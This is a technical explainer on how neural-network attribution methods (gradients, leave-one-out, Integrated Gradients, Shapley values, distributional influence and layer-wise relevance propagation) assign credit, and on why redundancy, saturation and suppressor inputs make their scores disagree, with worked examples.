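# How explanation methods assign credit inside neural networks, and why redundancy makes it hard

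## What it means to credit an input for a network's output

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into one or more output scores. The calculation can take millions of steps, and reading them would not tell anyone why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog". An explanation policy, called an attribution method in most of the literature, is a fixed rule for summarising that calculation. Given a trained network, one input and one output, it scores each part of the input, or each component inside the network, for its contribution to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the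 same idea to pixels and words in the input and to neurons and whole layers inside the network.

Dozens of these policies exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, notes that most quality measures can only rank methods against one another, because the correct scores are usually unknown. Part of the disagreement arises simply because different policies answer different questions.

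### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. For two inputs the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

This sum, z, is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron applies a simple non-linear function to z to produce its activation, a. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: a = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero outputs zero, and still does when its inputs change slightly.

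Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network then converts the logits into probabilities. An explanation of a classifier usually concerns the logit of one chosen class. Unlike the logit for "dog", the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the evidence for "cat" has weakened.

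### Two questions about credit

Influence-based policies credit an input according to how the output changes when that input is removed or varied. Propagation-based policies credit a part of the network according to the share of the output that passed through it. They start from the output score and pass it backward, dividing it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. The main family of propagation-based policies is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which the amount that arrives at a given part is called its relevance.

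The output's sensitivity to an input can differ from the amount that input contributes, even in a single sum. If the output is 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the total is 11. The output is more sensitive to x₁, since adding 1 to x₁ raises it by 3 and adding 1 to x₂ raises it by only 2, but x₂ contributes 8 of the 11. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines influence as the sensitivity of the output to a neuron, and attribution as the amount of the output that belongs to it. The paper classifies Integrated Gradients, a method that varies the input step by step from a blank reference, as an attribution method along with LRP because its scores add up to a total, although its procedure is influence-based. The classification therefore depends a little on whether one sorts methods by how they work or by what their scores sum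 to.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) show how much the answers can differ in practice. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations used as a standard model of chaos, and it forecast almost perfectly. Across 500 states of the system, the plain sensitivities had roughly zero correlation (between −0.08 and 0.02) with the scores from LRP and related methods. Part of the gap arises because those scores behave much like the sensitivity multiplied by the input's value, so a negative value flips the sign. Ignoring signs raised the correlation, but only to 0.35 at best. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families of methods answer distinct questions and that there is no single true explanation.

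The two ways of judging credit differ most when either of two causes would be enough on its own. Suppose Ana and Ben hold a door shut against someone pushing from outside, and either could hold it alone. If only Ana let go, the door would stay shut, and the same is true of Ben. Neither gets any credit if we judge by what would change when one of them lets go, but each gets half if we judge by the force they supply.

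A network with one ReLU neuron can reproduce this arrangement. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when Ana and Ben are pushing and 0 when they are not, and let the output be 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where 1 means "shut". When both push, the output is 1. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves it at 1, and setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Removing inputs one at a time therefore gives neither Ana nor Ben any credit.

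An input's influence depends only on what the network computes, but the share of credit it gets from a propagation rule can also depend on how the network computes it. In this network, the neuron's activation is zero when both inputs are on, so no credit passes back through it and the constant 1 gets credit for the whole output. A second network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), gives the same output in all four cases, but a propagation rule that follows only positive contributions assigns half the credit to each input.

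The opposite arrangement, in which two causes work only together, distorts scores in the other direction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a loan applicant whose short credit history and high credit use raise a risk score by 4, but only in combination. Correcting either one removes the full 4, so one-at-a-time removal assigns them a total of 8 points for an effect of 4. A method that splits the joint effect gives 2 to each. If the applicant also has past missed payments worth 3 and recent credit inquiries worth 2.5, a letter listing the two largest reasons by these split scores will omit credit history and credit use, even though correcting either one would lower the risk score most.

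### Three kinds of redundancy

Redundancy means that several parts carry the same information or can do the same job, so losing one changes little. It can arise in the data itself. For example, a network might have to output twice the temperature, given readings from two thermometers that always agree. It could compute x₁ + x₂, or 2x₁, or 5x₁ − 3x₂. At 10 degrees every version gives 20, but the shares of the two thermometers are 10 and 10, or 20 and 0, or 50 and −30. As long as the thermometers agree, no amount of data from them could distinguish the three networks. *A-FMI* (2021), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes the same problem with pixels, which closely resemble their neighbours. Redundant features don't affect the fit to the prediction, but small changes in them can change their scores widely. Each set of scores may correctly describe its own network, but it doesn't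 measure how informative each thermometer is.

Redundancy can also lie in parallel paths inside the network, where two components are active at once and either alone would be enough to produce the effect. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of one neuron that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political ones, both feeding a third that promotes the names of countries. If either one alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum activation, switching off just one has little effect, and a search that tests components one at a time would discard both. Mueller argued that redundancy is very common in trained networks, but said that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. He added that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each still has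 a measurable effect of its own.

A backup does nothing until something else fails. If Ana is holding a door shut and Ben stands behind her, ready to lean on it only if she slips, then Ana alone is holding it, but it would stay shut without her. Philosophers call this preemption, and it is a problem for the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. David Lewis worked out the best-known theory of this kind in 1973 and later revised it fairly radically in response to doubts about preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Overdetermination is equally a problem for the simple version. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) observes that when two separate sets of causes are each sufficient for an effect, no member of either set is a "but-for" cause.

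Researchers have found backup components in language models. Mueller writes that switching off components one by one would reveal a component but miss its backup. This holds as long as the backup makes up for only part of the loss, since a complete backup would hide the first component too. If a method divides credit into shares, a score of zero fairly describes a backup that was idle on a given input, because it passed nothing along. However, that score is a poor guide to what would happen after a repair or an edit to the network.

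### Two ways of not contributing

Credit can also go to parts that do not deserve it, and "not contributing" has two meanings that are easy to run together.

The first is disconnection, where no path leads from the input to the output, so changing the input cannot affect the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) builds such a case by arranging several photographs in a grid and giving each its own classification head, the last stage of the network, so that one photograph cannot influence another's score. Any credit a photograph receives for another's score is therefore an error, whichever question the policy is meant to answer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that some methods make this error.

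In the second sense, the model uses the input even though it carries no information about the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and be unrelated to age. But normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high for the patient's age. Age is then a suppressor, an input unrelated to the target that the model uses to cancel noise in another input.

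Their simplest mathematical case has two inputs, x₁ = y − x₂ and x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is noise unrelated to it. Adding the inputs recovers y exactly, so the best linear model gives them equal weight. If x₂ varies in the world, x₁ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the value of x₂ that goes into the model, the output changes by the full amount of the edit. Haufe and colleagues show that many popular methods, including LRP and Integrated Gradients, give credit to suppressors such as x₂, and they consider this a serious failing. It is one if the scores are meant to show which inputs are associated with the disease, but x₂ should get credit if they are meant to show which inputs the model's calculation needs.

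A strongly active neuron can still contribute little to a network's output if later layers make little use of its signal. Leino and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an image classifier, by keeping only selected neurons in one layer and checking how many pictures of a given class the reduced network still recognised. The full network recognised 14 per cent of chainsaw pictures, compared with 71 per cent when only the most influential neurons were kept and 21 per cent when only the most active were kept. They tried only five classes and reported the best selection for each, but the influence-based choice performed best in all five.

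### Faithfulness and its measures

The quality a good explanation should have is usually called faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Researchers measure it differently depending on what they take an explanation to claim. Infidelity compares the change in output predicted from the scores with the actual change when the input is disturbed. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the highlighted features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those features are removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

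Redundancy alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose a score gets 4 points if either A or B is present and 1 more if C is present. With all three present, the score is 5. One explanation ranks A as the most important feature, and another ranks C first. The first does better on sufficiency, because keeping only A preserves 4 points and keeping only C preserves 1. The second does better on comprehensiveness, because removing A leaves the score at 5 while removing C lowers it to 4. The two measures conflict even though both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues hold that such conflicts have no general solution and that the choice of measure has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

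They compare eight measures, all of which change the input and measure how the score changes. A propagation-based explanation divides up the output the network actually produced, so these measures test it on a question it wasn't designed to answer. As Haufe and colleagues point out, such tests also make a method that credits suppressors look faithful, because removing a suppressor does make the model's predictions worse.

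These distinctions matter when checking a model for hidden reliance on a feature. If a lender's model uses ethnicity indirectly, through both postcode and surname, an auditor who deletes either one alone will see little change, because the other still carries the information. The model can then pass the audit while still relying on ethnicity. A suppressor can cause the opposite mistake. A protected attribute such as sex may score highly only because the model uses it to remove sex-related variation from its other inputs. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so an error in the scores can lead a lender to give the wrong reasons.

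## Measuring influence with gradients, removal and averages

Influence-based policies all compare the network's output on the actual input with its output on some other input. They differ in how far they move the input and in whether they move its parts separately or together. A small linear function is enough to show what each policy calculates:

f = 3a − 2b + 0c

With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 5, the output is 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. c doesn't affect the output, even though it has the largest value.

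### The gradient

The gradient lists the output's rate of change with respect to each input xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the example it is (3, −2, 0), because raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, raising b by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02, and changing c leaves it unchanged.

Software computes a neural network's gradient by backpropagation. It runs the network forward on the input, then works back from the output, multiplying the slopes of the steps along each path and adding the results for all the paths that lead to the same input. One forward and one backward pass give every input's score, even if there are millions of inputs.

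Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to explain an image classifier. Near a given image, the class score is roughly a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. The paper scored each pixel by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, and used the largest value across the channels for colour images. A small change to a high-scoring pixel therefore changes the class score a lot. The resulting maps helped to locate objects, although the network had learned only from class labels. In a 2013 localisation contest, their method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner.

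The gradient needs no baseline because it concerns only tiny changes to the actual input. For the same reason, it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Such scores show how to alter the input to get a desired change in the output, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues explain in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures contributions instead. In the linear example it gives (6, −2, 0), which adds up to the output of 4. It costs no more than the gradient, and it looks as though it needs no baseline either. In fact zero is built in, because the scores come from the approximation

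f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁ × ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ × ∂f/∂x₂ + …

which estimates how much the output would change if every input went to zero, on the assumption that the slopes stay the same all the way there. An input that is already zero gets no credit.

It isn't always clear what zero stands for. Higgs and colleagues point out that in the Lorenz-63 system, the state with all three variables at zero lies away from the states the system visits. Standardising the data, by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its spread, makes zero the average state. This routine step can therefore change what the scores mean. The same caution applies to the basic form of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks.

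### Removing inputs one at a time

Leave-one-out replaces a single input with a baseline value, runs the network again and records the change:

score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Here x′ᵢ is the baseline value of that input. In the linear example, setting a to 0 lowers the output from 4 to −2, so a scores 6. Setting b to 0 raises the output to 6, so b scores −2, and c again scores 0. This method is the natural choice for finding out what would happen if one input were missing and the rest stayed the same. It works on any model because it only requires running it, but it takes one forward pass per input, plus one for the original. A 100 by 100 pixel image would need 10,001 passes.

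A single pixel rarely matters much, so researchers usually cover a whole patch of the image, which is called occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object.

The size of the patch affects the result. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Ancona and colleagues found that the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large, probably because a small patch leaves enough of the object visible for the network to recognise it.

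The result also depends on what replaces the removed part of the picture. A grey square can itself affect the network's score, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) warns that the score may drop simply because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to fill the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the picture, but this requires a second model to generate them.

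### Why the policies agree on a linear function

Gradient times input and leave-one-out both give (6, −2, 0) in the example because the slope with respect to a is 3 whatever the values of a, b and c. Ancona and colleagues show that leave-one-out with a zero baseline equals the input's value multiplied by the average slope as that input moves from zero to its actual value, which makes it a kind of gradient times input. When the slope is constant, its average over any set of points equals its value at any one point.

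They also prove a converse. Suppose the scores of any group of inputs must add up to the change in output when that group is removed. Gradient times input, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients can all meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. A single number per input cannot record how inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues found the methods equivalent on a very shallow, nearly linear network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

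So if two of these methods use the same baseline but give different scores, the network must be nonlinear somewhere between the baseline and the input. The plain gradient is an exception. It isn't multiplied by the input, so its scores have different units and differ from the others even on a linear function.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

One common form of nonlinearity is saturation, where the output stops responding to an input after a certain point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

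f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Yet setting x to 0 would remove the whole output.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to average the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the input, so that it includes the stretch where the function was still rising. The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average slope for each input by the distance that input travelled:

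score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′)

In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In the linear example, the slopes are constant, so averaging leaves the scores at (6, −2, 0).

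The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the route is divided into tiny steps, each step changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of the slope times the small change in that input. Adding up the steps gives the total change in output. Each input's score is the sum of its own terms across the steps, so the scores add up to the same total.

A computer has to approximate the average from gradients at a limited number of points. Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. If we divide the route into equal steps and average the slopes at their ends, a single step gives a score of 0.034, the same as gradient times input. Five steps give 0.578, fifty give 0.944 and three hundred give 0.985.

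Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5 per cent of the actual difference in output, although a strongly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the error by comparing the two figures. More recently, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods on tables of data, used 50 steps, and *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from brain recordings, used 100.

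The choice of baseline is harder to check. Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the total being divided. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image, or vectors of zeros in place of words. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and an explanation that used it as the baseline would partly describe the alteration.

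Even a black image has a drawback as a baseline, because a pixel that doesn't change between the baseline and the input gets no credit. Black pixels therefore score zero even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour. The EEG study ran the method with two baselines, one with no signal and one of random noise with the same average and variance as the training recordings.

The choice of baseline can greatly affect the scores, even for a product of two inputs. If f = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 1, because only x₂ has changed. Sarpong and Commey argue that both answers are valid for their own comparisons. That seems right, but it makes a published score hard to interpret without its baseline. The path from baseline to input can also be a problem. Higgs and colleagues note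 that a straight line between two realistic weather states may pass through states that make no physical sense, where the network's gradients may be unreliable.

### Shapley values

Shapley values average over combinations of inputs instead of points on a line. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods.

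The procedure starts with every input absent and adds them one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders of arrival. Grouping together the orders in which the same inputs came earlier gives the usual formula:

score of xᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out xᵢ. Here d is the total number of inputs, s is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before xᵢ. In all six orders of the linear example, a adds 6, b adds −2 and c adds nothing. Shapley values satisfy completeness because the changes in any single order add up to the difference between the output with all the inputs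 and the output with none.

Leave-one-out measures the effect of adding xᵢ last. If the other inputs have already saturated the output, adding xᵢ makes no difference, though it would have if added earlier. Averaging over subsets helps because it also counts those earlier positions. When Ana and Ben are both holding the door, each arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

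Shapley values can still disagree with Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. The output is like the number of pairs that one left shoe and three right shoes will make. Left shoes are always scarcer on the straight route from zero, so Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to left shoes. Shapley values give each kind half, because a pair appears only when the second kind is added, and each kind is added second in half of the possible orders. Leave-one-out gives full credit to both, since removing either leaves no pairs. The table gives the scores for this function and the two earlier ones, with zero as the baseline.

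| Policy | 3a − 2b + 0c at (2, 1, 5) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −2, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6, −2, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 6, −2, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6, −2, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 6, −2, 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Actual change in output from the baseline | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two averages in the shoe case somewhat subjective. It depends on whether we want to credit the input that limited the output or all the inputs the output required.

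Most networks can't run with an input missing, so computing Shapley values also requires a rule for filling in absent inputs. The replacement can be a fixed baseline, as in the table, or the result can be averaged over values drawn either at random from the training data or only from those likely given the inputs that are present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using likely values, but several of their approximations treat the inputs as independent, which amounts to drawing at random. If two thermometers always agree, random draws could pair a reading of 30 degrees with one of 5, a combination that never occurred in training. Drawing likely values avoids this, but it can give credit to a thermometer the network doesn't use, because its reading reveals the other's.

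The choice matters even for a linear function. If the inputs are independent and the missing values are drawn from the data, each input's score is its weight times its difference from its average. In the running example, if the average value of a were 2, a would score 0 despite its weight of 3.

Shapley values also take by far the most computation of these policies. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of inputs, which for 20 inputs is more than a million runs, and Sarpong and Commey treat about 20 as the practical limit. Beyond that, researchers sample some of the orders. They can also use Kernel SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee that runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients would exactly equal the Shapley values if the sample included every subset. Even sampling is slow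 for images. Adding 10,000 pixels one by one in a single order takes about 10,000 runs, while Integrated Gradients can explain the same image with a few hundred at most.

### Influence inside the network

The policies described so far explain one output in terms of the network's inputs. Leino and colleagues proposed a more general measure, distributional influence, which also covers internal neurons and whole classes of inputs. It requires three choices.

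- The slice is the place where we cut the network in two. The part before the cut, h, turns the input x into a list of activations z, and the part after it, g, turns those activations into the output.
- The quantity of interest is the number we want to explain. It could be the score for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible".
- The distribution of interest, P, says which inputs to average over, and how much weight each one gets.

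The influence of neuron j is then the average partial derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to that neuron's activation:

χⱼ = ∫ ∂g/∂zⱼ P(x) dx, with the slope taken at z = h(x)

Computing this takes one forward and one backward pass for each input in the sample, followed by an average. If we place the cut at the input itself, certain choices of P reproduce some of the earlier policies. When P puts all its weight on a single input (a point mass), the result is the plain gradient. When P spreads its weight evenly along the straight line from a baseline to the input, the result is the average gradient used in Integrated Gradients, and multiplying it by each input feature's change from the baseline gives the Integrated Gradients scores. When P covers slightly noisy copies of the input, the result is a version of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients to make the maps less speckled.

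Leino and colleagues derive the formula from three requirements. For a linear function, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. If two functions have the same slope with respect to an input wherever P puts weight, they must give that input the same influence. And when P is a mixture of distributions, the influence over P must be the influences over those distributions, mixed in the same proportions. If P is a single point, we can replace any smooth function with a linear function that has the same slopes there, so the influence is the gradient at that point. Any P is a mixture of single points, so the influence over P is the average gradient.

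The first requirement means that distributional influence gives (3, −2, 0) in the linear example, whatever distribution we choose. These scores don't add up to the output, and Leino and colleagues see no reason they should, because each score measures sensitivity rather than a share of the output. However, positive and negative slopes can cancel out when averaged. A neuron that raises the class score on half of the pictures and lowers it equally on the rest has an average influence of zero, even though it matters on every picture.

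Changing the quantity of interest changes which neurons stand out. Leino and colleagues measured how much neurons in an intermediate layer of VGG16 influenced the difference between its scores for "sports car" and "convertible". In most of the pictures they examined, the most influential group of neurons responded to the top of the car, which distinguishes the two classes.

The VGG16 test described earlier, which kept only selected neurons, used the first of the network's final layers, which has 4,096 units. For each class, Leino and colleagues ranked the units by their average influence on the class score over pictures of that class. They kept some units that raised the score most and some that lowered it most, and set the rest to zero. As few as 1 per cent of the units, or about 41, could match the full network's performance on a class, and the best results came from keeping less than a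 quarter. When they ranked units by average activation instead, they needed at least half of the layer to match the full network, and selections of around 1 per cent recognised no pictures of the class.

The full network was a modest standard, since it recognised at most 65 per cent of the pictures in any of the five classes. Even so, the large contrast with activation is good evidence that influence picks out units the network can use to identify a class. The test is weaker evidence about the units that were switched off. If several groups of units carry the same information, keeping one group may be enough, even if the full network also used the others.

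In a separate test, Leino and colleagues checked whether the same units matter from one picture to the next. They switched off units in order of influence and tracked how fast the class score fell. A single ranking for the whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each picture. That was not true of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients, which is unsurprising because a pelican can appear anywhere in a photograph.

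## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output among inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs the network once, on the input being explained, and passes the resulting score back through the layers. It doesn't need a second input for comparison.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method. They defined it by a set of constraints instead of a single formula, and pointed out that different formulas can meet the constraints and give different scores. The main constraint is conservation, which requires every layer to have the same total relevance:

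output = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the inputs

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide an output among inputs. Take the linear function 3a − 2b + 0c used earlier, with a = 2, b = 1 and an output of 4. If we divide the 4 in proportion to the absolute size of each term, a gets 3 and b gets 1. The shares sum to 4, but b gets positive credit even though it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues use a rule like this as a counterexample, and prefer one that keeps the sign of each term, which here gives 6 to a, −2 to b and 0 to c.

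### The basic rule

LRP divides relevance using numbers from the forward pass. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, which is its activation times the weight between them. Neuron j adds up these contributions and its bias bⱼ to get its pre-activation zⱼ. On the way back, neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, and the basic rule, often written LRP-0, sends each neuron below it a share in proportion to its contribution:

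message from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Without biases, the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to 1 for each neuron j. Each neuron then passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

A neuron's bias also takes a share of its relevance. Suppose a neuron has input contributions of 2 and 1, a bias of 1 and a relevance of 4. The two inputs get 2 and 1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. In general, the inputs to neuron j receive a total of Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), where Rⱼ is the neuron's relevance, bⱼ is its bias, and zⱼ is the sum of its input contributions and bias. Bach and colleagues suggest that the bias's share can be spread over the inputs if necessary.

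In a large network, most of the output can be assigned to the biases instead of the inputs. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, applied the basic rule to VGG16 on 200 photographs. On average, 92 per cent of the class score went to the biases, because the positive and negative scores of the pixels nearly cancelled out. The scores add up to the output only if the biases are included, and a heatmap of the pixels leaves them out. Other steps of the calculation can also contain implicit biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports that the constants in batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, are often much larger than the explicit biases.

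### A network worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how the rule works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 5. The output's relevance is 5. Since h₁ contributes 3 to y and h₂ contributes 2, their relevances are 3 and 2.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 1 and 2 to h₁, so they get 1 and 2 of its relevance of 3. They contributed 3 and −2 to h₂, which add up to a pre-activation of 1. The fractions are therefore 3 and −2, and since h₂ has a relevance of 2, x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets −4. In total, x₁ scores 1 + 6 = 7 and x₂ scores 2 − 4 = −2. These scores add up to 5, which is the combined relevance of h₁ and h₂.

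Gradient times input gives the same answer. Raising x₁ raises y at a rate of 1 through h₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 through h₂, so the slope for x₁ is 7. The slope for x₂ is 1 − 2 = −1. Multiplying each slope by its input gives (7, −2).

This holds for any ReLU network without biases. Suppose that in some layer each neuron's relevance is its activation times the output's slope with respect to it, Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ. This is true of the output itself, whose slope is 1. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the division by zⱼ in the message cancels out:

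(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

An inactive neuron has no relevance, and no gradient passes back through it. The messages to neuron i therefore add up to aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ over the active neurons j. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂y/∂aᵢ, so relevance also equals activation times gradient one layer down, and so on to the inputs. If the network has biases and each is included in its neuron's zⱼ, the input scores still equal gradient times input but no longer add up to the output.

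The two methods differ for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues prove that, if the rule's small stabilising term is negligible, LRP follows the usual chain rule except that it replaces each activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. For the S-shaped function tanh at an input of 2, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio about 0.48, so LRP passes back nearly seven times as much as the usual chain rule would.

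Because of this equivalence, the basic rule has the same weakness as the gradient, which can change abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. In the example, keep x₁ at 1 and raise x₂ towards 3. Just below 3, h₂ is almost zero and hardly affects the output, which is close to 4. Yet the basic rule gives scores close to (7, −3), because the contributions to h₂ are large even though they nearly cancel. Just above 3, h₂ is off and the scores are close to (1, 3), so x₂'s score has changed sign even though the output has barely changed.

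Deep networks have millions of neurons that can switch like this. When Gibaru and Nyiri added very slight noise to 40 photographs, 176 of VGG16's 13.6 million ReLU neurons switched. The network's output changed by only a few parts in a million, but the basic rule's scores changed by 1.5 per cent. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the last few layers of an image classifier.

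### Rules for stability and for positive evidence

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

message from j to i = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign of zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Bach and colleagues introduced the term ε because dividing by a pre-activation close to zero can make messages extremely large. The term absorbs some relevance, so conservation no longer holds exactly. It has the most effect on neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. With ε = 1 in the hidden layer of the example, a much larger value than usual, the messages from h₁ shrink by a quarter and those from h₂ by half.

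The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. Let zᵢⱼ⁺ be a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, zᵢⱼ⁻ the same for negative contributions, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ their totals:

message from j to i = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

A common choice is α = 2 and β = −1, which assigns supporting evidence twice the neuron's relevance and opposing evidence −1 times that relevance, so the two shares sum to the original amount. Some later papers reverse the sign of β and write the condition as α − β = 1 instead of α + β = 1.

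Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. In the example, the rule divides h₁'s relevance as before, but x₁ gets all of h₂'s relevance of 2 because x₂'s contribution to h₂ is negative. The scores are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and z-plus. It replaces each weight w in the basic rule with w + γ × max(0, w), which enlarges the positive weights. A γ of zero gives the basic rule, and when activations are positive, as they are after a ReLU, a very large γ gives z-plus. In the example, x₂'s score rises from −2 towards 2 as γ increases, and crosses zero at γ = ⅓.

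| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 in the hidden layer | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
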